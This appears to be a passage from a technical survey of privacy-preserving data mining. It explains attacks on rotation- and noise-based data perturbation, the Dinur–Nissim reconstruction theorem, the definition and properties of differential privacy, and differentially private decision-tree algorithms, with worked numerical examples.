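Suppose a table holds ages and salaries in thousands, and the owner rotates it and then shifts every point by the same amount. The attacker knows the records of A, B and C and wants D's:

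| Person | True age | True salary | Released column 1 | Released column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 48 | 14 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 66 | 38 |
| C | 20 | 70 | 16 | 38 |
| D | ? | ? | 36.8 | 52.4 |

The released rows have no names, so the attacker first has to find A, B and C. Their true records are 30, 40 and 50 apart, and the attacker looks for three released points with the same distances. The squared distances from D's released point to those of A, B and C are 1,600, 1,060 and 640. If D is p years older than A and earns q thousand more, then

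$$p^2+q^2=1600,\qquad (p-30)^2+q^2=1060,\qquad p^2+(q-40)^2=640.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives p = 24, and subtracting the third from the first gives q = 32, so D is 44 and earns 62K. The attacker can use the same three records to locate everybody else in the table. With only A and B, the attacker would have two candidates for D's salary, 62K and −2K, and could rule out the negative one.

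With n attributes, the attacker needs to know n linearly independent records (none is a weighted sum of the others) if the owner only rotates the table, and one more if the owner also shifts it. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009) showed in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* how to find the known records among the released rows and how to proceed with fewer of them. Their program searches for the largest group of known records that matches the released rows in only one way. On a real table of 18,668 records describing images of letters, with 16 attributes each, it found nearly all of the known records.

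When the attacker knows too few records to determine the rotation, many rotations fit them, and the attacker picks one at random. Any part of a target's record that is a linear combination of the known records is recovered exactly. The remaining part has the right length, d, but may point in the wrong direction, so the error is at most 2d. Rotation preserves d, so the attacker can calculate it from the release and choose the most exposed target. With four known records from the letter table, the attacker could estimate one other record to within 7% with a probability above 0.8. On an artificial table with 100 attributes, the attacker needed about 60 known records.

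The 7% is relative to the length of the whole record, which can make an attack look more accurate than it is. By the same measure, somebody who guessed 170 cm for everyone's height and arm span would typically be within 6%. The result also concerns the easiest target, and most people in the table would be harder to estimate. A data owner who knew which records the attacker had could withhold the records most exposed to the attack, as Liu, Giannella and Kargupta suggest, but owners seldom know this.

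As a defence, Chen and Liu added a little noise after the rotation and the shift. The attacker then has to estimate the rotation by regression and can no longer recover other records exactly. They measured privacy as half the attacker's typical error, in standard deviations of the attribute, and reported this measure for the least protected attribute. With a noise level of 0.1, three datasets scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour and support vector classifiers fell by less than 6%.

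On this scale, guessing the average scores 0.5. A score of 0.1 to 0.2 for height would mean a typical error of 2 to 4 cm, compared with 10 cm without the release. Once the attacker has undone the rotation, the only remaining protection is the same kind of additive noise as in 2000, in a much smaller amount. Chen and Liu advise that an owner who is sure the original data is secure can leave the noise out, but customers always know their own records, so some of the original data is always known to others.

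### A sample from the same population

An attacker who knows nobody in the table may still have data on similar people, such as a public census sample. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta showed that such data can be enough to undo a rotation. For example, a plot of sampled heights and arm spans forms an ellipse that rises to the right, and the released table forms the same ellipse at another angle. The attacker computes the eigenvectors of both covariance matrices and rotates the released data until the two sets of eigenvectors line up.

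Each eigenvector could point either way, which leaves 2ⁿ possible alignments for n attributes. The attacker tries them all and keeps the one that makes the sample look most like the release. In a test of 5,250 records, this took 143 seconds with two attributes and about 35 hours with twelve. The attack fails if the cloud of points is round, or so symmetric that flipping it along an eigenvector leaves it unchanged.

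They tested the attack on age, years of education and weekly working hours from the Adult census data, with samples between 2% and 20% of the size of the table. The recovered records were on average within 14% of the true ones at every sample size, and became more accurate as the sample grew. Chen and Liu set such attacks aside as less meaningful in practice, because once an attacker has many of the original records it is too late to protect them. That objection does not apply here, because the sample contained nobody from the released table.

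Liu, Giannella and Kargupta suggested random projection as a remedy because the covariance of the released data, averaged over all random matrices, has no preferred direction. But the owner multiplies the whole table by one matrix, and for any single matrix the covariance of the released data depends on the covariance of the original data. A release with enough columns to keep distances nearly exact also keeps the shape of the point cloud, which the attacker needs.

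### Trees grown directly on noisy records

In *Privacy Preserving Decision Tree Mining from Perturbed Data* (2009), Liu, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham returned to additive noise but skipped Agrawal and Srikant's reconstruction of each attribute's distribution. For a noisy value w and a possible split at t, their method calculates the probability that the true value is at most t, which is the probability that the noise R is at least w − t. If this probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the record goes to the left branch. They found that a threshold of 0.3 worked best for Gaussian noise and 0.5 for uniform noise.

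If the split is at a salary of 50K and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 25K, somebody who reports 60K has a 34% chance of truly earning 50K or less, so the record goes left. The method effectively moves the cut-off for noisy values up by about half a standard deviation, to 63K. With uniform noise and a threshold of 0.5, the cut-off does not move, so the method is the same as growing an ordinary tree on the noisy records. Like the interval measure, this probability depends only on the noise and does not account for how common each salary is.

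They trained on 10,000 Adult records with six numeric attributes and tested on 16,281 true ones. A tree trained on true data was 83.40% accurate. For Gaussian noise, the table gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

| Noise | Privacy loss by the entropy measure | Ordinary tree on noisy data | Threshold method | Tree after Agrawal and Srikant's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ratio 1.7 | 0.22 | 79.61% | 80.74% | 24.45% |
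| Gaussian, ratio 1.3 | 0.19 | 79.04% | 79.69% | 25.17% |
| Gaussian, ratio 1.0 | 0.16 | 77.73% | 76.63% | 69.32% |
| Gaussian, ratio 0.5 | 0.10 | 77.32% | 77.02% | 35.96% |
| Uniform | 0.26 | 80.29% | 80.29% | 78.72% |

About 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicted the lower income would be about 76% accurate. At the two highest levels of Gaussian noise, the new trees barely beat that and did slightly worse than ordinary trees. The reconstruction results are probably not a fair test of the 2000 method. The same noisy records gave 79% accuracy without any correction, so the 24% accuracy with reconstruction suggests a problem in how the experiment used the reconstructed values.

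They judged privacy by the entropy measure and the signal-to-noise ratio and did not measure how well an attacker could recover individual values. With uniform noise, the ratio for one of the six attributes was 53.6, so the typical noise was only 14% of that attribute's standard deviation. The single figure of 0.26 for the dataset does not show this. They also conclude that their technique increases privacy protection, but the collector receives the same noisy records as in the 2000 scheme, and an attacker can still carry out the step that the analysis omits.

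### A guarantee for records mixed together

Designers judged each of these repairs by the attacks or measures they had in mind, and it could fail against others. In *Differential Privacy with Compression*, Zhou, Ligett and Wasserman (2009) instead tried to prove a limit that would hold for any attack. They point out that the earlier privacy argument for random projection is only that there are more unknowns than equations.

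Their projection combines people's records, whereas the earlier one combined attributes. The owner multiplies a table of n people and p attributes by a random matrix with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. Each released row is then a sum of all n records with random Gaussian weights. The rows are independent draws from a multivariate Gaussian distribution whose covariance matrix is that of the data, computed without subtracting the averages. The release therefore depends on the table only through this matrix, and an attacker can learn about one person only through that person's effect on it.

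Their version of differential privacy compares only tables whose covariance matrices are within a stated distance of each other and have eigenvalues well above zero.

Even then, one record can change the probability of an extreme output by more than the cap allows. Suppose there is one attribute, and replacing one person's record changes its variance from 1 to 1.01. A released value of 2 is about 1.5% more likely with the larger variance, but a value of 40 is about 2,700 times as likely. The owner therefore discards any release whose covariances are too far from a reference table's, which happens with probability at most 1/n², and draws a new random matrix.

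The guarantee also limits the number of attributes. For the release to remain useful for finding principal components, p must in the worst case grow more slowly than

$$\frac{n^{1/6}}{\sqrt{\ln(2np)}}.$$

This is a growth rate, not an exact limit, but for a million people the expression is only about 2.5. In the special case where every value is 1 or −1, p must grow more slowly than $(n/\log n)^{1/4}$, which is about 16 for a million people. A release that contains little beyond covariances is also poorly suited to building a decision tree, which requires counts of the people on each side of a threshold.

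Under these conditions, the limit holds for any attack, including those that use known records or a sample of the population. It does not apply to a table in which one person's income is large enough to change the covariance matrix by more than the stated distance.

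## 2003 to 2006: from the Dinur–Nissim attack to differential privacy

In 2003, the year Kargupta and colleagues published spectral filtering, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if a data holder answers enough questions about a table accurately enough, anyone who sees the answers can work out most of the table, whatever kind of noise the answers contain. Within three years, efforts to determine which answers are safe to release had led to differential privacy.

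### Asking every question

Suppose n people each have a secret bit, such as 1 for a disease and 0 for no disease. An attacker picks any group of them and asks how many have a 1. The data holder may distort the answers in any way, as long as each is within E of the truth. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who knows everyone's other attributes and uses them instead of names to define the groups, as in "how many people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August have the disease?"

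The attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of n bits that agrees with every answer to within E. At least one such list exists, because the true list is one. Any such list is wrong about at most 4E people.

To prove this, let m be the number of people whom the list marks 0 but whose true bit is 1. The attacker asked about exactly this group. The true count is m and the list implies a count of 0. The answer was within E of both, so m is at most 2E. The same argument covers the people whom the list marks 1 but whose true bit is 0, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people in total.

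For example, suppose E is 1 and a list marks Ann, Bo and Cy as healthy when all three have the disease. The true count for the three is 3, so the holder must have answered at least 2. The list gives a count of 0, which differs from the answer by more than 1, so the attacker discards it. The attacker doesn't need to know which question rules out the list, because he asks them all.

With 100 people and answers within E = 5 of the true counts, the attacker gets at least 80 bits right. If half the people have the disease, that is much better than guessing. If only 10 do, somebody who marks everyone healthy gets 90 right, so the theorem proves a real loss of privacy only when E is small compared with the size of the rarer group.

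### Fewer questions and a linear program

One of Dinur and Nissim's attacks asks about every possible group of people, which nobody could do for even 100 people, because they form about 10³⁰ groups. Their other attack needs only about n(log n)² questions about random groups of n people, or roughly 100,000 questions for 1,000 people, but it works only if the error in the answers is well below √n.

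The attacker looks for n numbers between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers to within E, then rounds each to 0 or 1. Finding such numbers is a linear program, a problem in which every condition is a linear inequality, and computers solve large ones quickly.

The √n comes from how errors add up in random groups. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about m people, half in each direction. A random group contains about half of these people, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel, leaving a typical gap of √m/2 between the list's count and the true count. The list fails whenever this gap exceeds 2E. If m is 16E², the typical gap equals 2E, and about a third of random questions eliminate the list.

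With 10,000 people and answers within 10, this means that each question has at least a one-in-three chance of eliminating any given list with more than 1,600 errors. There are at most 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ such lists, but after 100,000 questions the chance that even one survives is negligible. The attacker therefore gets at least 84% of the bits right. If E were 100, the square root of 10,000, the same calculation would allow 160,000 errors, so it would give no limit at all. (The linear program allows fractions, so the full proof has to eliminate many more candidates. This is part of the reason for the logarithms in the number of questions.)

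Cohen and colleagues list several extensions. The secrets can be whole numbers or real numbers, such as salaries, instead of bits. The fast attack still works if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong, and a slow attack still works if 49% are.

### Why this applies to every accurate scheme

Both proofs depend only on the size of the errors, not on how the holder produces the answers. The holder might add noise to each answer, round it, swap values between records, or publish an altered table and let people count for themselves. No form of perturbation can therefore give accurate answers to every question and keep the table secret.

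A scheme can prevent the attack only by answering some questions inaccurately or by answering few of them. Warner's survey answers some inaccurately. To estimate a count from coin-flip answers, the analyst counts each reported yes as 1.5 people and each reported no as −0.5. In the survey of 1,000 people with 400 reported yeses, this gives 600 − 300 = 300, which is correct. For a random half of the 1,000, the typical error is about 19. But for the 400 people who said yes, the estimate is 600, when only about 225 of them are true yeses. That error is 375, and four times 375 is more than the number of people, so the theorem does not guarantee that the attack recovers any bits.

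Some useful questions are also safer to answer than questions about random groups. Cohen and colleagues note that a data holder can release histograms and threshold counts, such as the number of people under each age, with a formal privacy guarantee and an error well below √n. Decision trees need counts of this kind.

For years it was unclear whether the attacks mattered for ordinary publications, where an attacker doesn't choose which statistics are released. *Research highlights*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, describes how the US Census Bureau settled this by attacking its own 2010 tables. For 70% of census blocks, only one possible set of records was consistent with the published tables, so an attacker could reconstruct the records of 97 million people with certainty.

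Preventing reconstruction is a weaker goal than protecting privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a data holder who picks half the people at random and answers every question using only those people's true records, scaling up the counts. No attacker could recover 75% of all the bits, because the answers contain no information about the people left out, but the answers could reveal everything about the people chosen. A designer therefore needs a definition of privacy, since resisting one kind of attack is not enough.

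### Limiting how far a belief can move

Dwork and Nissim's 2004 paper proposed a definition of privacy for a data holder who answers at most T questions. The attacker knows every record except one and has a prior probability for some fact about that one. If p is the attacker's probability for a fact, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). The definition requires that, except with negligible probability, the answers change the log-odds of any fact by no more than a fixed amount. Dwork and Nissim called this amount δ, but it plays the role of today's ε.

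In their example, an attacker believes with probability 0.38 that a person has at least one of a set of attributes. If the limit is 0.1, the odds can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the probability stays between about 0.36 and 0.40.

To achieve this, the holder adds the result of many coin flips to each count. The noise grows roughly as √T divided by the allowed change, where T is the number of questions. If the holder limits T to much less than the number of people, n, the noise can stay below √n, which is roughly the sampling error of any survey of n people.

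In 2005, Blum, Dwork and colleagues, in *Practical Privacy*, extended the method from yes-or-no properties to any function with values between 0 and 1, and replaced the coin flips with Gaussian noise. Their variance must exceed

$$\frac{8T\,\log^2(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε limits the increase in the log-odds and δ is the probability of exceeding that limit. For 100 questions with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise has a standard deviation of about 460. In a random sample of a million people, a count of a property that half the population has already varies by about 500. They showed that an analyst can run several standard algorithms on such answers, including one that grows a decision tree.

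Both definitions describe what an attacker believes, so both need assumptions about those beliefs. Blum and colleagues assume that the attacker's prior beliefs about different people are independent, and their guarantee covers only noisy sums. The 2006 definition does not refer to the attacker's beliefs and applies to any computation.

### Why a release cannot keep every secret

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a data release should teach nobody anything new about any individual. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can meet this goal.

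They give an example in which a person's exact height is a secret, and somebody knows only that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact reveals little until a statistical agency publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, after which anyone who knows the fact can calculate her exact height.

The general proof uses any useful release as the key to a coded message. Suppose a hospital will report whether more than half its patients recovered, and an outsider thinks yes and no are equally likely. Somebody who knows the answer tells the outsider, "Either Alice has the disease and the report will say yes, or she doesn't and it will say no." This doesn't change the outsider's probability that Alice is ill, because the outsider considers both answers equally likely. When the report comes out, the outsider learns whether she is ill.

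Dwork and Naor extend this to reports that are only approximately accurate, so adding noise does not help unless it makes the report useless. They call their attacker "arguably contrived". But the more practical point is that the attacker learns Terry Gross's secret even if she was never in the data, so a promise to the people in a dataset should concern what their participation changes.

### The definition

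Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith supplied that promise in 2006. In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, they called it indistinguishability, and a colleague, Michael Schroeder, suggested the name "differential privacy". Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a table and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two tables x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

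$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S] + \delta.$$

The 2006 paper dealt with the case δ = 0, and a related paper by some of the same people added δ later that year. The probabilities come only from the procedure's random choices, not from any assumption about the data or the attacker.

In the add-a-person version of the definition, one of the two tables contains an extra person. In the change-a-record version, the tables differ in one person's values. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in an updated version of the paper, note that a procedure that satisfies the add-a-person version with ε satisfies the change-a-record version with at most 2ε. The calculations below use the change-a-record version.

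Warner's coin survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3 (about 1.1) and δ = 0, because the factor is at most three.

### Why the odds can move by at most e^ε

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a target person's record has some property, and assume for now that the attacker already knows everybody else's records. When δ is 0, seeing the output t of the whole procedure changes the attacker's odds by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction, for every output, property and prior. The proof is the one that Evfimievski and colleagues used for amplification, with t in place of one person's report. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by a ratio. The numerator is the average probability of t over the target's possible records with the property, and the denominator is the average over those without it, both weighted by the attacker's prior. No possible record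 makes t more than e^ε times as likely as any other does, so the ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε.

If the attacker doesn't know the other records, the probability of t given each possible value of the target's record is an average over what the other records might be. The bound still holds if the attacker's beliefs about the other records don't depend on the target's record, because all these averages then use the same weights. Otherwise the weights can differ, and the proof fails at this step.

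For somebody who starts with a 10% suspicion, the highest possible posterior depends on ε as follows:

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | A 10% suspicion can become at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

A guarantee with ε = 10 is still a proved limit, but it would let an output turn almost any suspicion into near certainty. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice of ε to policy, though it can't be arbitrarily small if the outputs are to be useful. Changing at most n records, one at a time, turns any table of n people into any other, so the probability of an output can differ between two tables by a factor of at most e^(nε). If ε is far below 1/n, each output is almost equally likely for every table and reveals almost nothing about the data.

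When δ is positive, a few outputs can move the odds further. Let B be the set of outputs more than e^(2ε) times as likely under the target's true record as under a given alternative record. If Pr(B) is the probability of B under the true record, the definition gives Pr(B) ≤ e^(−ε) Pr(B) + δ, so Pr(B) is at most δ/(1 − e^(−ε)).

δ is therefore harmless only when it is tiny. The website that publishes each user's true answer with probability 1 in 1,000 satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. With δ = 0, it fails the definition for every finite ε, because it can publish a "yes" only if the true answer is yes. Dwork and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they compare probabilities by their ratio, and they reject what they call a "lottery" philosophy that sacrifices a few people's privacy each time. They advise a δ much smaller than 1/n.

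### Laplace noise

The 2006 paper also gave a simple way to meet the definition. The sensitivity of a calculation is the most that changing one person's record can change its result. For the number of high-risk applicants under 25, the sensitivity is 1. For the sum of salaries between 20K and 150K, it is 130K. The holder computes the true result and adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is

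$$\frac{1}{2\lambda}\,e^{-|y|/\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The density peaks sharply at zero and falls by the same proportion with each further unit of distance. Moving the peak by one unit therefore changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/λ).

In the six-applicant table, three high-risk applicants are under 25. With ε = 0.5, λ is 2, and the holder might publish 3.4. The density of this answer is proportional to e^(−0.4/2) when the true count is 3. If one of them had been older, the true count would have been 2 and the density proportional to e^(−1.4/2). The ratio is e^0.5, or 1.65. A published answer of 300 would give the same ratio, and an answer of 2.5 would give a ratio of 1.

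Neither the Gaussian nor the uniform noise of the 2000 scheme caps the ratio in this way.

The noise on a count does not depend on how many people are in the table. With ε = 0.5 its standard deviation is 2.8, which is almost as large as a count of 3 but negligible next to a count of 30,000. For the average salary of 10,000 people, the typical error is about $37. If salaries are spread evenly over the range, choosing a different 10,000 people would typically change the average by several hundred dollars.

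### Post-processing and composition

Further processing of a differentially private output cannot weaken its privacy guarantee. If a procedure g uses only the output t and fresh randomness, then each result of g corresponds to a set of outputs t, and the definition already limits how much the probability of any such set can change when one person's data changes. This property, called post-processing, covers filtering, Bayes estimates, linear programs and methods not yet invented, including those that combine the output with other data.

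Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, recommend denoising results before using them. For normally distributed data, one of their formulas multiplies the noisy value by w²/(w² + σ²), where w² is the variance of the true values. Attackers used the same shrinkage on individual records in 2005. Applied to a differentially private result, it improves accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee.

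Under composition, the ε values of repeated releases add up. If one procedure has ε₁ and another has ε₂, both with δ = 0, then the probability of a pair of outputs changes by a factor of at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, so the two together have ε₁ + ε₂. This holds even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. A holder can therefore set a total in advance and stop answering when it is used up. Dwork and colleagues point out that the rule also covers two hospitals that share patients but don't coordinate. If each publishes with ε, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

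A result that is ε-differentially private for one person is kε-differentially private for a group of k people, because changing all k records is the same as making k single-record changes.

Composition explains how the definition deals with Dinur and Nissim's attack. For Gaussian noise, it is convenient to describe the privacy loss by μ, the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) interprets μ as the difficulty of a test. Telling two neighbouring tables apart is at least as hard as telling whether one number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. Over several releases, the squares of the μs add up, as *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) sets out:

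$$\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\dots+\mu_T^2}.$$

A data holder who answers n counting questions with a total μ of 1 must therefore add noise with a standard deviation of √n to each answer, which is the size of error at which the linear-programming attack stops working.

### The 2000 scheme at "100% privacy"

We can also apply the definition of differential privacy to Agrawal and Srikant's noise. Each user sends their own noisy value, so the table contains one record, and the definition compares any true value with any other. For age, the most extreme comparison is between 20 and 80. At 100% privacy, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is as wide as the whole range.

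For uniform noise, α is 31.6 years. A 20-year-old reports something between −11.6 and 51.6, and an 80-year-old something between 48.4 and 111.6. The two ranges overlap by only 3.2 years, or 5% of the width of each. A 20-year-old therefore has a 95% chance of sending a report that an 80-year-old could never send. The definition requires

$$0.95 \le e^{\varepsilon}\times 0 + \delta,$$

so δ is at least 0.95, however large ε is. A δ of 1 would permit publishing the true ages. At the 25% and 50% levels, where the trees were most accurate, the two ranges don't overlap at all and δ is 1.

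For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation is the range divided by 3.92, so μ is 3.92. Balle and Wang proved exactly which pairs of ε and δ such noise satisfies. The smallest δ for a given ε is

$$\delta=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. With ε = 0, this gives δ = 0.95, the same as for uniform noise. But as ε grows, the δ for Gaussian noise falls towards zero, and the δ for uniform noise does not. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 24.

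This number is large because a typical report is strong evidence of a person's age. For a 20-year-old, the strength of that evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely the report is at age 20 than at age 80. Balle and Wang show that it follows a bell curve with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ, here 7.7 and 3.9. A typical report is therefore e^7.7, or about 2,200, times as likely at the true age as at age 80. An ε of 24 is about four standard deviations above the mean, and only a few reports in 100,000 exceed it.

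So Gaussian noise does carry a formal guarantee, but the guarantee allows the odds to change by a factor of 20 billion. Suppose an attacker knows that somebody is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and guesses by checking whether the reported age is above 50. The attacker will be right 97.5% of the time, whether the noise is Gaussian or uniform. The noise does hide smaller differences, such as the one between the ages of 40 and 45, where ε is only about 1.2.

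The agreement gets worse with each attribute. Every attribute at 100% privacy adds another μ of 3.92, so d attributes together have μ = 3.92√d. The last column assumes that the attacker knows the person has either the lowest value on every attribute or the highest on every attribute:

| Attributes, Gaussian noise | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.92 | 24 | 97.5% |
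| 2 | 5.54 | 38 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 6.79 | 51 | 99.97% |
| 9 | 11.76 | 118 | over 99.9999% |

The nine-attribute row describes a record with as many attributes as the records in the 2000 experiments, all at the same level. Even this row leaves out the class label, which Agrawal and Srikant's users send unaltered. When that label is someone's credit risk, the scheme has δ = 1 and gives it no protection.

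A user could add Laplace noise to their age before sending it and get a strong privacy guarantee. With ε = 1, the noise scale λ would be 60 years and the standard deviation 85 years, compared with 15.3 years in the 2000 scheme. If true ages are spread evenly, the collector would need about 14 times as many people to estimate the average age equally well. If the user sent ten attributes under the same total ε, each would need ten times as much noise.

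### Correlated attributes

The interval measure failed on correlated data because Agrawal and Srikant measured each attribute separately. The definition compares two entire records, and the proof allows any prior over entire records. An attacker's knowledge that tall people have long arms is part of that prior. It affects the initial odds, but the release can still change the odds by at most a factor of e^ε.

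Suppose ten yes-or-no questions have the same true answer for each person, and the person randomizes each answer with fresh coin flips. Each reported yes multiplies an attacker's odds that the true answer is yes by three, so ten yeses multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Composition gives the same factor as the bound for the whole record, so the guarantee already accounts for this gain.

The same applies to the ten correlated test scores. Spectral filtering and the Bayes estimate are computations on the released record, so the post-processing property covers them. If the collector set the noise for the record as a whole, these methods can reveal as much as the guarantee allows, but no more. If the collector promised ε = 1 for each score separately, the guarantee for the whole record is ε = 10, and when the scores share a common component, an attacker can use most of that weaker guarantee to learn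 a single fact.

The collector has to add enough noise for the worst case, even with ten unrelated attributes, where no single fact can use up the whole allowance. This means the collector does not need to know the correlations in advance.

The guarantee also makes some questions impossible to answer without data from many people. Dwork and colleagues consider records of d yes-or-no attributes, which people randomise before sending. They prove that, for most sets of attributes, an analyst cannot tell what share of people have an odd number of yeses in the set unless the number of people grows roughly as 2^(d/3), which is about a million for 60 attributes.

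### What the definition leaves out

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from drawing conclusions about a person from facts about the population. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an attacker knows that Alice smokes. A study links smoking to lung disease, and the attacker concludes that she is at high risk. Alice may lose her insurance because of the study, but the attacker would have concluded the same if she had not taken part. Studies exist to find such facts, and a definition that forbade finding them would forbid the research. Dwork and Naor accept that a bad disclosure can still happen and promise only that the presence of her data will not be what causes it.

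This becomes harder to accept when the facts come from a few relatives. Suppose a household of ten catches a disease together or not at all, and a hospital publishes the number of infected patients with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. An attacker knows the other patients' results and thinks the household is as likely to be infected as not. Because the household changes the count by ten, the published number can change the attacker's odds by a factor of e^5, or 148, which makes the attacker 99.3% sure about every member. If the household changed the count by only one, the factor would be at most e^0.5, or 1.65, and the attacker would be at most 62% sure. Laplace noise is as often positive as negative, so when the household is infected, the attacker becomes 99.3% sure at least half the time.

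An attacker who already knew the results of the other nine would learn almost nothing about the tenth from the count, but would not have needed the count. Attackers who know less can therefore learn more from it, which undermines the common description of differential privacy as protection against someone who knows every record but one. To rule out this case, the proof had to assume that the attacker's beliefs about other people did not depend on the target.

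Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that no method can provide both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data came about. In his 2012 lecture slides on that work, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, Machanavajjhala gives correlations as a reason to adapt the definition to each domain.

One adaptation treats the household as a single unit. With a sensitivity of 10, λ rises from 2 to 20, and the household as a whole has ε = 0.5. For Gaussian noise, *Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling* (2025) gives the corresponding rule that a group of k people has a loss of kμ. Both methods require deciding in advance who belongs to each group. In the Pufferfish framework, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed in 2012, the designer makes that decision explicit by listing the facts to protect and the ways the data might have arisen, including who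 might have infected whom. The guarantee holds for those cases.

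## 2005 to 2026: decision trees trained with a proved guarantee

Agrawal and Srikant added noise to every record and then estimated the class counts that a decision tree needs. A collector who holds the true records can instead add noise to the exact counts. One person changes a count by at most 1, however unusual their record is, so a little Laplace noise is enough to hide them. A tree built only from the noisy counts has the same guarantee as the counts, by post-processing. But people then have to trust the collector, which Agrawal and Srikant's scheme was meant to avoid.

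The groups at one level of a tree contain different people, so each record affects only one of them. Noisy counts for all the groups on a level therefore use no more ε than a count for a single group, a rule known as parallel composition. Counts on successive levels concern the same people again, so their ε values add up. (Most papers on private trees use the add-a-person version of the definition, and so do the calculations below.)

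### Private ID3

Blum and colleagues started from ID3, a tree-growing program that Ross Quinlan published in 1986. It works on attributes with a few possible values, such as age group or type of job, and gives each value its own branch. Their private version repeats these steps at every node:

1. Take noisy counts of the people at the node and of the people in each class.
2. If no attributes remain, or if the noisy total is too small compared with the noise, stop and label the leaf with the class that has the largest noisy count.
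3. Otherwise, for every remaining attribute, take noisy counts of the people with each value and of the people with each combination of value and class.
4. Use these counts to score the attributes, and split the node on the one with the highest score.

If $N_j$ is the noisy number of people with value $j$ of attribute $A$, and $N_{jk}$ is the noisy number of those who belong to class $k$, the score is

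$$\bar V_A = \sum_j \sum_k N_{jk}\,\log\frac{N_{jk}}{N_j}.$$

The score is zero if all records with the same value belong to the same class, and it becomes more negative as the classes mix. Without noise and with logarithms to base 2, the score for the six loan applicants is −2.8 if the age groups split at 25 and −5.2 if they split at 40. The program leaves out terms with very small counts because noise can change their logarithms a lot.

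Blum and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the chosen attribute is nearly as good as the best one. The designer decides how large a shortfall to tolerate. The smaller the tolerance, the more people a node must contain before the program may split it.

The drawback is that the total ε must be divided among many counts. Fletcher and Islam (2016), in *Decision Tree Classification with Differential Privacy*, calculate that with m attributes and d levels, each count receives only 1/(2md) of it, or a hundredth with ten attributes and five levels. They also point out that half of the total ε is wasted, because adding up the class counts for a value already gives the number of people with that value.

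### Choosing a split with the exponential mechanism

Most of those counts describe attributes that the program then rejects, although all it needs from a node is the name of a good attribute. In 2010, Arik Friedman and Assaf Schuster obtained the name directly with the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar had introduced in 2007. It makes a private choice from a list of options. Each option $z$ has a score $u(z)$, computed from the true data, and the program picks an option at random with

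$$\Pr(z) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,u(z)}{2\Delta}\right),$$

where Δ is the most that one person can change any score.

Adding a person changes each score by at most Δ, so each option's weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An option's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and that sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of any choice therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the privacy guarantee.

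Suppose a node has 1,000 people. An attribute's score is the number of them the tree would classify correctly if it split on that attribute and labelled each branch with its most common class. One person can change this score by at most 1. If three attributes score 800, 790 and 700, then with ε = 0.1 the program picks them with probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0.4%. It often picks the second-best attribute, which classifies only 10 fewer people correctly, and almost never the worst. With 100 people and scores of 80, 79 and 70, the probabilities are 39%, 37% and 24%, so the choice is not much better than a random one.

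Friedman and Schuster compared this simple score with the Gini index and with information gain, the entropy-based measure that ID3 uses. According to Fletcher and Islam, the simple score gave the most accurate trees on the Adult census data. One person can change the simple score only slightly, so the choice needs less randomness. A fourth measure, gain ratio, was unusable because there is no limit on how much one person can change it.

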